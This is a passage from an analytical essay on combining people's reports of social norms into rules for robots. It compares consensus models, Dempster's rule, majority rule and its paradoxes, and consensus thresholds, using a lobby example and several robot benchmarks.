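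In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus theory to World Values Survey data from ten countries and compared people's answers with those of ten language models. Some models had higher competence scores than the human respondents in some domains. Pothugunta and Lalor caution that these high scores show closeness to the majority's pattern of answers, not better cultural knowledge.

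Later versions of the theory allow for several cultures. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) models answers on an ordered scale, such as Malle's terms for norm strength, and can sort respondents into subgroups, each with its own consensus answers. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) cover continuous answers and correct for respondents who shift or stretch their use of the scale. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) goes furthest from assuming a single truth, allowing multiple "ground truths" when subsets of respondents hold incompatible views.

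With enough questions, a model of this kind would probably identify groups A, B and C in the lobby without being told who belonged to each. It would return three answer keys, each a good estimate of one group's norms. But better estimates would not settle which key the robot should follow.

### Dempster's rule of combination

Robot researchers have also used Dempster–Shafer theory's rule for combining evidence. The same theory underlies the intervals in the Sarathy learner. Suppose an action must be exactly one of required, permitted or forbidden, where "permitted" means optional. Each source of evidence distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of these answers. Mass on {permitted, forbidden} supports the claim that the action is not required, without favoring either answer. Mass on the set of all three answers represents ignorance.

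Dempster's rule multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other, and gives the product to the answers that both sets have in common. If they have none, the product counts as conflict. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest until it adds up to 1 again:

$m_{12}(C) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{A \cap B = C} m_1(A)\,m_2(B), \qquad K = \sum_{A \cap B = \emptyset} m_1(A)\,m_2(B)$

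*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) illustrates this with an invented people, the Flarps. One Flarp, speaking freely in a library, says that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Another, a café worker whose boss has just scolded him, says to put shoes on. A listener might give the first statement a reliability of 0.9 and the second only 0.3. The conflict is then 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the belief that shoes are not required is 0.63/0.73, or about 0.86. Averaging the two statements would not account for the possibility that the second speaker was saying what his boss wanted to hear.

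This approach requires a way to estimate the reliabilities. Olson suggests that listeners estimate how honest they themselves would be in the same situation, but concedes that an artificial agent lacks the experience to do this.

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) uses a simpler version in a system that learns norms from English sentences. For each statement, the system assigns a mass of 0.9 to one answer and 0.1 to ignorance. In the paper's example, an agent hears five statements about eating on a bus, two saying that it is permitted, two that it is forbidden and one that it is required. The resulting belief is about 0.47 each for permitted and forbidden, and 0.04 for required. The system adopts a norm only when the midpoint between its belief and plausibility reaches 0.9, so it adopts none of the three.

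If a sixth person says that eating is permitted, the belief in "permitted" jumps to about 0.90 and the system adopts it, although only half of the six statements support it. With these masses, each additional statement in favour of an answer multiplies its odds by roughly ten. This follows the logic of the jury theorem and is reasonable if the speakers are independent and almost always right. In a divided community, however, it turns a small majority into near certainty. For example, if 11 people in the lobby are from group A and all say that filming is permitted, while the other nine say that it is forbidden, the rule gives a belief of 0.99 that it is permitted.

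### Zadeh's paradox

Dempster's rule can also return an answer that neither source believed. Suppose one source gives "forbidden" a mass of 0.99 and "permitted" 0.01, while another gives "required" 0.99 and "permitted" 0.01. The products are:

| | Second source: required (0.99) | Second source: permitted (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| First source: forbidden (0.99) | conflict, 0.9801 | conflict, 0.0099 |
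| First source: permitted (0.01) | conflict, 0.0099 | permitted, 0.0001 |

The conflict adds up to 0.9999. The rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, so "permitted" ends up with a mass of 1. The robot then treats as certain something that both sources considered very unlikely. The paradox is named after Lotfi Zadeh, a critic of the rule whose papers on it include *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986).

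The rule ignores the order of the answers, so it does not treat "permitted" as a compromise between "forbidden" and "required". If one source assigns 0.99 to "permitted", the other assigns 0.99 to "forbidden", and both assign the remaining 0.01 to "required", the robot becomes certain that the action is required.

The rule's result is logically correct if both sources are completely reliable, because the first gave "required" a mass of zero and the second gave "forbidden" a mass of zero, which leaves only "permitted". But no survey respondent should be trusted that much.

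Olson calls the rule dictatorial when a source leaves no room for doubt, because that source can then erase another's answer completely. He repairs this by setting aside a small mass for ignorance before combining, and scaling down the other masses to make room. If both sources above set aside 0.1, the result is about 0.47 each for "forbidden" and "required", and only 0.01 for "permitted". The result depends on how much they set aside. If they set aside only 0.0001, the three answers come out roughly equal.

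Other repairs change what happens to the conflict. Yager's rule moves it all to ignorance, so the robot learns almost nothing from the two sources. Dubois and Prade's rule assigns each conflicting product to the set of answers involved, which puts 0.98 on {forbidden, required}. That describes the evidence well but doesn't settle whether the robot should act. Murphy's method averages the masses before applying Dempster's rule, and Sarathy and colleagues replaced Dempster's rule with a weighted mean. Both therefore bring back some of the compromise that treating reports as evidence was supposed to avoid.

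### Whose reports lose weight

Weighting people by agreement favours those who agree with the majority. In the lobby, group A matches the head-count majority on all three actions, because it is the majority. Group B matches it only on greetings, and group C only on the warning. If each person's weight is their number of matches, the weights are 3, 1 and 1, and support for filming becomes

$\frac{3 \times 0.55}{3 \times 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.20} \approx 0.79$

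which is up from 55%. The same weights also change the mean strengths, to +0.25 for greetings, +0.13 for filming and -0.06 for the warning. The ordinary respondent-weighted mean had sided with B on every action, and the new one sides with A on every action.

These weights also make a group's influence on one question depend on its answers to unrelated questions. If C went along with the majority and reported that it wanted greetings, it would match the majority on two questions, and its opposition to filming would count double. Support for filming would then fall to 72%. Respondents therefore have a reason to report the majority view on questions they care little about, so that their answers carry more weight on the questions that matter to them.

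This scheme is cruder than the full consensus model, but some robot researchers have used agreement even more simply. *RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 2,000 videos that tests whether AI models can judge if a robot's action would be appropriate. To limit cultural bias, the researchers recruited Chinese students as annotators and focused on videos with Chinese characters. They gave the candidates a qualification test of 20 samples and removed those whose agreement fell below the group average. Four of the remaining eight people judged each video, and the team left out actions on which they didn't agree strongly enough.

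Removing everyone who scores below the average removes somebody whenever the scores differ, even if every annotator was careful. Suppose the 20 people from the lobby include 11 members of A, five of B and four of C, and each person's score is the average share of answers they have in common with each of the others. Members of A score 68%, members of B 47% and members of C 44%, and the overall average is 58%. The cut would remove everyone in B and C, and support for filming among those left would be 100%. Che and colleagues also cite the high accuracy of most annotators as evidence that their labels are reliable, but that accuracy is partly a result of having chosen these annotators for their agreement.

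*RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each person's answers with their own answers to the same scenarios at another point. This benchmark, from the same laboratory, tests whether AI models can predict which robot actions a particular person prefers. The team recruited 20 people and kept the ten whose questionnaire answers differed most. Each annotated 1,800 scenarios, and 20 scenarios came up twice without notice. The agreement between a participant's two sets of answers determines how much that participant counts in a model's overall score. This weighting does not change the recorded preferences.

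A designer could use similar weights to combine norm reports. If everyone in the lobby answered consistently, they would all keep the same weight and support for filming would stay at 55%. Unlike agreement with others, self-consistency can therefore distinguish carelessness from dissent. It misses some errors, since a person who believes in an illusory norm will probably repeat the mistake. It can also penalise someone who finds a question a close call and answers it differently the second time.

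Weighting by self-consistency may still favour the majority somewhat. Romney and colleagues cite a study by Boster in which people identified manioc plants in gardens, and those who agreed most with others were also the most consistent when retested. But plant names have a shared standard, so the link may be weaker for norms on which groups really differ.

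## Following the majority: overall, local or by group

Weighting reports by agreement gives the majority most of the influence indirectly. Majority rule does so explicitly, by adopting the answer that more people give. It also needs less data, because respondents only have to say yes or no to a norm.

With several groups or sites, "majority" can mean different things. The head-count majority is the answer given by more than half of all respondents, whatever their group or site. A local majority is the answer given by more than half of the respondents at one site, and it applies only there. A majority of groups is the answer chosen by more than half of the groups. Each group's members vote on its answer, and each group counts once, whatever its size. The same reports can produce a different norm under each version.

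### May's theorem

The best-known argument for majority rule on a single question comes from the mathematician Kenneth May. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule with four properties. Suppose each respondent answers +1 (for the norm), -1 (against) or 0 (indifferent), and the rule returns +1, -1 or 0 (a tie). The properties are:

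- Decisiveness: the rule returns exactly one result for every possible combination of answers.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if respondents swap answers.
- Neutrality: if everyone reverses their answer, the result reverses too.
- Positive responsiveness: if the result is a tie or in favour, and one respondent moves towards "for" while nobody else changes, the new result is in favour.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of people on each side matters. Suppose the two sides are equal and the rule returns "for". If everyone reverses their answer, neutrality requires the result to become "against". But the numbers on each side have not changed, so the result must still be "for", a contradiction. Equal sides must therefore produce a tie. Positive responsiveness then means that one extra supporter turns the tie into "for", and further supporters keep it there.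 By neutrality, the same holds for "against".

Anyone who rejects majority rule on a single yes-or-no question must therefore give up at least one of these properties. For each property, *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen, 2009), a presentation on May's paper, gives a rule that breaks it. For example, counting one person's vote twice breaks anonymity, and requiring a two-thirds majority for one side breaks neutrality. A rule that returns a tie unless everyone agrees breaks positive responsiveness, because one more supporter usually changes nothing.

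For robot norms, neutrality is the easiest property to question. It requires treating "film" and "don't film" alike, but being filmed against your will may be worse than not being filmed when you wanted to be. Neutrality is an assumption of May's theorem, so the theorem is not a reason to accept it.

May's theorem also leaves out intensity. If respondents could only answer +1, 0 or -1, the respondent-weighted mean would be positive exactly when more people were for the norm than against it, so averaging and majority rule would give the same answer on whether to adopt it. They can differ only because the full scale has grades in between. The theorem therefore can't show that a designer who has those grades should ignore them.

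May's theorem also does not single out majority rule when there are more than two options. Hansen quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's objection that many methods then satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting (the option with the most first choices wins) and adding up ranks. Robots often have more than two options. In *InterSocialBench*, the most popular action in a scenario was the first choice of 51.5% of respondents on average, so in many scenarios no action can have had a clear majority.

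The majority view also depends on whether respondents are asked which action they most want or which actions are appropriate. In one of the benchmark's scenarios, a robot with a low battery has a task in about 25 minutes. Eleven of 16 respondents most wanted it to charge, and only one most wanted it to keep the user quiet company. But when respondents marked which actions were appropriate, 14 of 17 accepted charging and 12 of 17 accepted quiet company. A majority therefore permits both actions, although almost nobody would choose quiet company first.

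Finally, the theorem covers one question at a time, and majorities on linked questions can contradict each other.

### Majority labels in a robot benchmark

*RobotEQ* (Fang, Lian and colleagues, 2026) used majority vote to build a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell proper from improper robot behaviour. The paper comes from the same laboratory as RobotEQ-Video and RobotEQ 3.0. Its benchmark uses about 2,000 images of places such as hotels, hospitals and homes. An AI model generated actions for a robot in each scene, and annotators labelled each action as proper, improper or invalid, without seeing whether the model had generated it as an example of proper behaviour.

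Three annotators judged each action, and the label that at least two of them chose became the answer. If all three chose different labels, more annotators judged the action until one label had a majority. Experts reviewed actions with low agreement and could discard them. The final benchmark has 3,171 actions, 63% of them labeled "proper".

The majority view among three annotators is a poor guide to the majority view in a closely divided population. Suppose three annotators were drawn at random from the lobby, where 55% favour filming. Their majority would label filming "proper" about 57% of the time and "improper" the other 43%, so the label would depend mostly on who was drawn. For greetings, which 80% favour, the three would match the head-count majority about 90% of the time.

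Fang and colleagues kept the individual answers and use them in one of their scores. On this score, a model that calls an action improper gets no credit if all three annotators called it proper, and half credit if only two did. But their main score uses only the majority label, so a model that gives the lone dissenter's answer is marked wrong.

The annotators were also a narrow group, all with university backgrounds and knowledge of AI. Fang and colleagues chose the seven by their accuracy on a 20-item test, whose answer key was a majority vote that an expert had checked. They acknowledge that the pool lacks cultural diversity. The results may therefore reflect these annotators' judgements and not general social principles, and a larger panel from the same pool would not fix this.

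### The case for local majorities

A robot that works at several sites doesn't need the same norm at each. Suppose 100 people use site X and another 100 use site Y. At X, 60 want a norm and 40 don't, while at Y, 10 want it and 90 don't.

| Rule | Norm at X | Norm at Y | People who get their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-count majority | no | no | 40 + 90 = 130 |
| Local majority | yes | no | 60 + 90 = 150 |

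This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Let $y_k$ be the number of people at site $k$ who want the norm and $n_k$ the number who don't. A common rule satisfies either $y_k$ people at every site or $n_k$ people at every site, while local majorities satisfy the larger number at each site. So, for any norm,

$\sum_k \max(y_k, n_k) \;\geq\; \max\left(\sum_k y_k,\; \sum_k n_k\right)$

The gain from local rules comes only from sites whose majority disagrees with the overall majority, and it equals the vote margin at those sites. Here X is the only such site, with a margin of 60 - 40 = 20.

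The result extends to several norms if they are independent of each other. Fritsch (2022) notes in *The Price of Majority Support* that following the majority on each question maximizes the number of matches between people's answers and the outcome. Following the majority separately at every site therefore gives the most matches that any set of local norms can achieve.

However, the argument assumes that a norm at one site affects only the people there. Filming at X might also affect staff at Y if they can watch the robot's stored recordings. The argument also favours ever smaller sites, because splitting a site in two can never reduce the number of people who get their answer. Repeated splitting would eventually give everyone a private norm, which is impossible for a robot that greets people in a shared room.

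The count leaves out visitors and people who move between sites. Suppose 40 people from Y spend the day at X, and they split in the same proportion as the rest of Y, with 4 for the norm and 36 against. X now contains 64 people who want the norm and 76 who don't. If X keeps the norm its regular users voted for, that satisfies 64 people at X, and 54 of the 60 who stayed at Y are also satisfied, for a total of 118. The common rule would still satisfy 130. In this example, following local majorities satisfies fewer people than the common rule once more than 25 people from Y are at X.

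A designer could ask the people who are present instead of the regular users, but then the norm at X might change whenever the mix of people does. Even stable local norms burden people who move around, since they have to remember that the robot records them in one building and not in the next.

Following local majorities can also leave local minorities worse off. The 40 people at X who oppose the norm belong to the overall majority, so they would get their way under a common rule but lose to the other 60 under local rules. The ten people at Y who want the norm lose in both cases.

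### The referendum paradox

A robot that moves between sites may still need one norm for all of them, for example because its owner can install only one set of rules. One option is to give each site or group one vote and follow the majority of those votes. Small groups then count as much as large ones, as they do in the group-weighted mean.

This can produce a norm that most people oppose. Suppose a hospital has three wings of 100 people each and is considering whether its robot should wake sleeping patients for routine checks:

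| Wing | For | Against | Wing's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 51 | 49 | for |
| South | 51 | 49 | for |
| East | 0 | 100 | against |
| Total | 102 | 198 | for, by 2 wings to 1 |

Two of the three wings favour the norm, so the robot adopts it, although only 34% of people support it. This result, known as the referendum paradox, occurs because the norm's supporters win narrowly in two wings while its opponents win the third by a wide margin. An overall majority vote would reject the norm and satisfy 198 people, while following each wing's own majority would satisfy 202.

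With many groups of equal size, a norm can pass with the support of just over a quarter of all people, if they make up slightly more than half the members of slightly more than half the groups. The share can be even smaller when groups differ in size. If two wings have ten people each and the third has 280, six supporters in each small wing are enough to pass a norm with 4% support overall.

Researchers have mostly studied the paradox in elections. It occurred in the US presidential election of 2000. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, calculated its probability for districts of equal size. With three large districts, it is 16.2% if each voter decides by tossing a coin, and 12.5% if every division of the votes within a district is equally likely. With many districts, the coin-tossing probability rises to about 20%.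 The probability falls when one side has a clear lead among all voters.

The paradox seems to be rarer in practice. Lahrach and Merlin (2010), in *Assessing the probability of the referendum paradox*, examined French local elections from 1985 to 2004 in 93 departments (administrative regions). When they counted only the votes for winning candidates, one of their four methods, the paradox occurred in an average of 6.4 departments per election, or about 7%. Neither figure transfers directly to robot norms. When groups are equal in size, the paradox occurs if the side that wins most groups wins them by a smaller total margin than its opponents win the rest. This could easily happen if one culture or profession is united against a norm and the others are closely divided.

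Giving larger groups more weight makes the paradox less of a problem, but even weights exactly proportional to size can produce it when each group casts all its weight for one side, as the three equal wings show. Another option is to weight groups by the square root of their size, which falls between equal and proportional weights. However, Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues (2014), in *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations*, found that square-root weights do not always minimise the probability of the paradox in a coin-tossing model with three jurisdictions.

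### Anscombe's paradox

Most people can also be unhappy with the results when every norm has a head-count majority behind it. The standard example, which Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, use to introduce the problem, has five people and three questions. Suppose the questions are whether a robot should greet people, film them, and interrupt them with warnings:

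| Person | Greet | Film | Warn | Questions on which the person loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | 2 |
| 2 | no | yes | no | 2 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 2 |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

Each question gets three yeses and two noes, so the robot does all three things. But three of the five people disagree with the result on two of the three questions. If all five voted between this norm set and one under which the robot does none of these things, and each chose the set that matched more of their answers, the second set would win by three votes to two. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

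The robot that does all three things still matches more answers than a robot that does nothing, nine of the 15 against six. Persons 4 and 5 raise the total by getting everything they want, while the other three each get their way on only one question, one short of a majority. A designer might prefer a compromise that greets and films but doesn't warn. It matches eight answers and gives four of the five people their way on two questions, but person 3 now loses on all three. Fritsch proves that with three questions, there is always a norm set that at least half the people support and that matches at least five-sixths as many answers as the question-by-question majority.

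The paradox cannot occur if the average majority across the questions is at least three-quarters. For it to occur, more than half of the people must lose on more than half of the questions, which puts more than a quarter of all answers on the losing side. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) shows that the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of people disagrees on fewer than about 41% of the questions. Groups with different norms may well meet neither condition, but that doesn't mean that the paradox occurs.

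Counting questions also leaves out how much each one matters. Person 1 might care only about greetings and be perfectly content. Baharav and colleagues let people weight the questions themselves and show that the three-quarters test still works with the weighted average. But when people's weights differ, the norm sets with majority support can be very far from the question-by-question majorities, so a small compromise like the one above may not be possible.

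### Majorities in the lobby

In the lobby example, 80% of respondents favour greetings, 55% favour filming and 75% oppose the warning. A head-count majority therefore gives group A everything it wants. A majority of groups allows only greetings, because A and B favour them, B and C oppose filming, and A and C oppose the warning.

| Rule | Robot's norms | A gets | B gets | C gets | Matching answers |
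|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-count majority | greet, film, don't warn | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 70% |
| Majority of groups | greet, don't film, don't warn | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% |

Under majority of groups, each group gets its answer on two questions, and the share of matching answers falls by only about three percentage points. This is a strong argument for the method here, but the loss is small only because A has a slight majority. If A made up 90% of respondents, banning filming would go against 90% of them. The result also depends on how respondents are grouped. If A counted as three groups, allowing filming would win three to two.

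Both rules go against the two strongest reports in the example, C's -0.9 on greetings and B's +0.9 for the warning.

Local majorities give the same result as the head count because the lobby is one site. The two would differ only if the groups used different parts of the lobby or came at different times. If mostly members of B were there at night, for instance, the robot could follow B's norms then.

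### Permanent minorities

The usual defence of majority rule against complaints like B's and C's is that majorities shift. Someone who loses on filming may win on greetings, so over many questions everybody gets their way reasonably often. This is plausible if people's answers to different questions are largely unrelated, but it fails if the same people are always on the winning side, as A's members are in the lobby. Members of B and C win only when they agree with A, and their answers never change a result.

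Anonymity doesn't prevent this, because it protects only individuals. Checking how often a group wins isn't enough either, because a group that happened to share A's view on 60% of norms would win 60% of the time without having any influence.

Real groups are rarely as united as A, which helps the defence. If a fifth of A's members opposed filming, support would fall to 44% and filming would lose. A has 55% of respondents, so it can outvote everyone else combined only if at least 91% of its members agree. A group with 80% of respondents would need only about 63% of its members to agree. The claim that majorities shift therefore becomes less convincing as the largest group grows beyond a bare majority, and it is least convincing for small minorities, who need the reassurance most.

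Following local majorities helps a permanent minority only if its members are concentrated at certain sites. A group that makes up 10% of all respondents can set the norms at a site where it makes up 60%, but if it makes up 10% of every site, it may be outvoted at all of them.

Another approach lets people put more of their votes on the questions they care about. Baharav and colleagues mention storable votes, which people can save for later decisions in which they have more at stake. A survey could similarly give each respondent three votes to divide among the three lobby questions. Suppose A's members put one vote on each question, B's put all three on the warning and C's put all three on greetings. For every 100 respondents, the warning then wins by 75 votes to 55, greetings lose by 60 to 55, and filming wins unopposed. B and C get their answers on the questions they feel most strongly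 about, but A, whose strongest wish was for greetings, does not.

This works only if A's members don't anticipate it. If they did, they could put 61 of their 165 votes on greetings, 76 on the warning and the other 28 on filming, and win all three questions again.

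## Adopting only norms that enough people share

Under majority rule, a robot can adopt a norm that 51% of people want and 49% oppose. A consensus threshold requires more agreement. If agreement falls short of the threshold, the robot adopts no norm on that question.

### From a supermajority to unanimity

Let $q$ be the threshold, a share above one half. If at least $q$ of the respondents want the robot to do something, the rule returns a norm in favour. If at least $q$ of them don't want it to, the rule returns a norm against. Otherwise, it returns nothing. Two-thirds is a common choice for $q$, and unanimity ($q = 1$) is the strictest. A high enough threshold can prevent contradictions between linked norms.

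Princeton CITP's *Learning Privacy Expectations by Crowdsourcing Contextual Informational Norms* describes this approach for privacy norms. The researchers ask users a question about each norm and calculate its approval score, the share of responses that approve. They can then keep the norms that reach a simple or two-thirds majority and single out contentious ones for further attention.

### Weak agreement may mean that there is no norm

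A threshold fits the definition of a norm better than majority rule does. Li and colleagues describe norms as guidelines that most members of a community acknowledge, and Malle, Rosen and colleagues require a "sufficient number" of people to demand them of each other. If 55% of the people in a lobby want the robot to film and 45% don't, it seems more accurate to say that they disagree and have no norm than that the lobby has a norm in favour of filming. Majority rule can return "no norm" only in a tie, and an average near 0 looks the same as a permission.

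A threshold also makes the labels from small panels less arbitrary. Under majority vote, the label for filming in the lobby depends mostly on which three annotators are drawn. If the three had to be unanimous, they would produce no label 74% of the time, which better reflects the real disagreement. But unanimity in a small panel is still weak evidence of a shared norm, because about a third of the unanimous panels would call filming "improper" and the rest would not.

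The definition doesn't specify how large the share must be, and a sensible threshold depends on how researchers ask people about norms. In the study by Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, a two-thirds threshold would reject most of the norms that people listed freely, but in the yes-or-no task it would accept many prohibitions that came from other scenes.

### Requiring agreement in every group

A norm can have high overall approval even if nobody in one group supports it. In the lobby, 80% of respondents want greetings, but the other 20% are everyone in group C. To avoid adopting such a norm, a designer can require an approval rate of at least $q$ in every group. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues report in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026) that Remesh, an online platform for public deliberation, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. The organisers typically choose the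 groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project.

Polis, another such platform, multiplies the groups' approval rates instead. Participants write short comments and vote on each other's, and the software sorts them into two to five groups by how they voted. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the score of a comment $c$ as

$\prod_{g} \frac{1 + N_{agree}(g,c)}{2 + N(g,c)}$

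where $N(g,c)$ is the number of votes from group $g$ on the comment and $N_{agree}(g,c)$ is the number that agree. The added 1 and 2 make a group without any votes count as one half, and hardly matter once many people have voted.

With three large groups of equal size, a comment with 75% approval in each group scores 0.42. A comment with 100% approval in two groups and 25% in the third has the same overall approval but scores 0.25. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the measure is meant to work against the "tyranny of the majority", and even one small group united in opposition can keep a comment's score low.

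Polis uses the score to rank comments, so anyone who wants a consensus threshold has to add one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used the score to select principles from the public for training a language model. It set the threshold at 0.723 to get as many ideas as an existing set of principles contained, and acknowledged that there was no "true" reference point. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), software drafted policy clauses from the statements with the most agreement across groups, and the facilitators decided which clauses to keep.

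A fixed cut-off on the product also becomes stricter as the number of groups rises. If all groups approve at the same rate, a score of 0.723 requires 85% approval in each of two groups, but 90% in each of three. A cut-off on the lowest approval rate requires the same approval from each group, however many groups there are.

The two measures can also give different rankings of how widely norms are shared. In an example from Blair and colleagues, one group has 70 members and another has 30, and 60 people in total approve of a statement. If 42 of them come from the larger group and 18 from the smaller, both groups approve at a rate of 60% and the product is 0.36. If 30 come from each group, the rates are 43% and 100%, and the product rises to 0.43, even though most of the larger group doesn't approve. Only the first split would pass a threshold of one half in every group.

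### Finding situations that everyone accepts

*Multi-user Norm Consensus* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2024) requires unanimity but makes it easier to reach by looking for narrower situations in which everyone agrees. The method is meant for devices in shared spaces, such as a care robot in a nursing home that has to decide whether to play music for the residents in the room.

For each action and context, a user's preference is +1 (appropriate), -1 (inappropriate) or 0 (unknown). On the scale of norm strength, 0 instead means that an action is optional. Some contexts are more general than others. For example, "files" includes "voice recordings".

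In their example, three co-workers meet in a room with a smart assistant that can share data. Anna approves of sharing files but not voice recordings. Ben approves of sharing files. Claire approves of sharing if people are notified. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It extends each preference from general contexts to more specific ones, unless the user has said otherwise. Ben's approval of sharing files now covers voice recordings, but Anna's doesn't. The algorithm also adds the context "files other than voice recordings", which Anna and Ben both approve.
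2. It cancels a user's approval of a general context if that user objects to something within it. Anna's approval of "files" disappears, but her approval of "files other than voice recordings" remains.
3. It sets aside every context to which anyone objects.
4. Among the remaining contexts, it looks for a small and general combination in which each user approves of at least one context. This is a version of the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together include everyone.
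5. It turns the combination into a norm and searches again until it finds no more.

After step 2, the preferences are:

| Context | Anna | Ben | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Voice recordings | -1 | +1 | 0 |
| Files other than voice recordings | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| People are notified | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Step 3 removes voice recordings. Anna then approves only of "files other than voice recordings", and Claire approves only of "people are notified". Ben approves of the first context, so everyone approves of at least one of the two. The resulting norm permits the assistant to share files other than voice recordings if people are notified.

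Nobody asked any of the three about this exact situation. Claire never mentioned files, but the algorithm infers that her approval of sharing with notification includes them. The guess is reasonable, though it would be wrong if she had been thinking of meeting notes and the files were staff records.

The method produces only permissions and prohibitions. Serramia and colleagues leave out obligations because an action can be appropriate without being required. The method could therefore let the robot in the lobby warn people about hazards, but never require it to.

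They tested the algorithm on 4,200 artificial sets of preferences, each with 100 contexts and five users. It found 179,296 consensuses and took about 0.04 seconds for each on a 2018 laptop. The test measured computing time and involved no real users, so it doesn't show whether people would accept the norms. The number of consensuses peaked when the algorithm had about 20% of the preferences, because more information also revealed more disagreement. Some apparent consensus may therefore disappear when users report more of their preferences.

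Five users is also a small group. If each person independently has a 95% chance of accepting a norm, all members of a group of five will accept it 77% of the time, but all members of a group of 50 will accept it only 8% of the time. Serramia and colleagues suggest requiring approval from a minimum number of users instead of all of them, though they didn't test this. This would change only step 4, so it would help when some preferences are unknown, but a single objection would still remove a context in step 3.

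### The default decides contested questions

The assistant in the example has no norm about voice recordings, because Anna objects and the algorithm assumes that Ben approves. Serramia and colleagues leave such cases unregulated. If the assistant may do anything that no norm forbids, it will share Anna's recordings, although only she gave an opinion on them. It won't share them if it may do only what a norm permits.

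Any threshold, combined with a default, favours the people who like the default, even though the threshold itself treats "film" and "don't film" alike. Suppose the threshold is two-thirds and the robot doesn't film by default. People who want it to film then need two-thirds of the respondents, while their opponents need only slightly more than one-third to stop it. If the robot films by default, the advantage is reversed.

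In the lobby example, the thresholds give these results:

| Rule | Greeting | Filming | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of respondents | greet (80% for) | no norm (55% for) | don't warn (75% against) |
| Two-thirds of every group | no norm | no norm | no norm |
| Unanimity | no norm | no norm | no norm |

If a norm needs the support of two-thirds of respondents, filming is the only behaviour that depends on the robot's default. If the camera is off by default, the robot behaves as it would if a majority of groups decided each norm. If the camera is on by default, it behaves as it would if a majority of respondents decided, which favours group A.

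Under unanimity, the robot's default decides all three questions. If the robot does nothing without a norm, group C gets its way on all three because it opposes every action, even though it has only 20% of the respondents. A and B get their way on one question each. If the robot does all three things by default, C gets its way on none, and A and B get their way on two each.

Even doing nothing by default favors one side. Here, a robot that stays silent about a hazard goes against group B. Another option is to forbid whatever is contested, as the most-restrictive rule does. Whoever chooses the default, whether a manufacturer or a building manager, has more influence when the threshold is higher.

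Group thresholds make blocking even easier. If two-thirds of every group must agree, slightly more than a third of C, or about 7% of all respondents, can block a norm. This protects C from greetings if the robot is silent by default, but it also lets A keep the camera on if that is the default.

The results also depend on how a designer counts weak reports. Suppose any strength between -0.25 and +0.25 counts as having no view. Support for greetings then falls to 55%, below two-thirds, because B's +0.2 no longer counts. On the warning, 25% of respondents are in favour and nobody is against. The warning fails if two-thirds of all respondents must support it, but passes unanimously if the designer counts only people with a view. The same reports can therefore produce a norm against warning, no norm, or a norm in favour of it.

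Researchers who build benchmarks can avoid the default by dropping contested cases, which a robot in a real lobby can't do. Che and colleagues collected more than 100,000 human annotations for RobotEQ-Video and ended up with more than 16,000 labelled actions. If all the annotations were judgements of actions, and four people judged each action, they started with about 25,000 actions and roughly a third got no label.

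It could, however, report them to people who can settle them. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes Recursive Public, a project led by the policy institute Chatham House and the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan. The team was concerned that too much emphasis on consensus can hide the variety of opinions, so it grouped related statements by theme instead of selecting the most popular ones. Representatives of vTaiwan said they use such statements only as a starting point for in-person negotiations. The three groups in the lobby could similarly meet to discuss filming, but the robot would need a default until they agreed.

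### A better option can create agreement

People who disagree about two options may agree on a third. In the household robot survey by Li and colleagues, this happened in the scenario where the robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to the next dish. The mean ratings for two of the options were:

| Option | US | China |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| Do nothing | 1.66 | 4.21 |

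If the only options had been interrupting and doing nothing, Americans would have strongly preferred interrupting, and Chinese respondents would have mildly preferred doing nothing. Their ratings of doing nothing differed by 2.55 points, the largest difference between the two countries in the published results. But both samples gave their highest rating to discreetly telling only the owner. A designer who had left out that option would have found a cultural conflict and missed a single norm that would have suited both countries.

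Telling the owner might still not pass a consensus threshold, because Li and colleagues report mean ratings, and an option can have the highest mean without two-thirds of respondents supporting it. They suggest that the countries rated doing nothing differently because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, the groups disagreed partly about how dangerous the situation was, and a description that made the danger clear might have brought their answers closer.

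Serramia and colleagues' algorithm narrows the situation to find agreement, while the quiet warning changes what the robot does. Both approaches could help in the lobby. Group C objects to greetings aloud but might accept a nod, and the groups that dislike interruptions might not mind a hazard warning on the robot's screen. However, someone has to think of these options and ask people about them. A compromise can also lose what one side cared about, for example if nobody sees the warning on the screen.

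Respondents all answered as the robot's owner, so the survey found agreement only among owners that they should be told first. Nobody answered as the guest, who might well prefer to hear about the allergy directly.

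## Obeying the most restrictive norm

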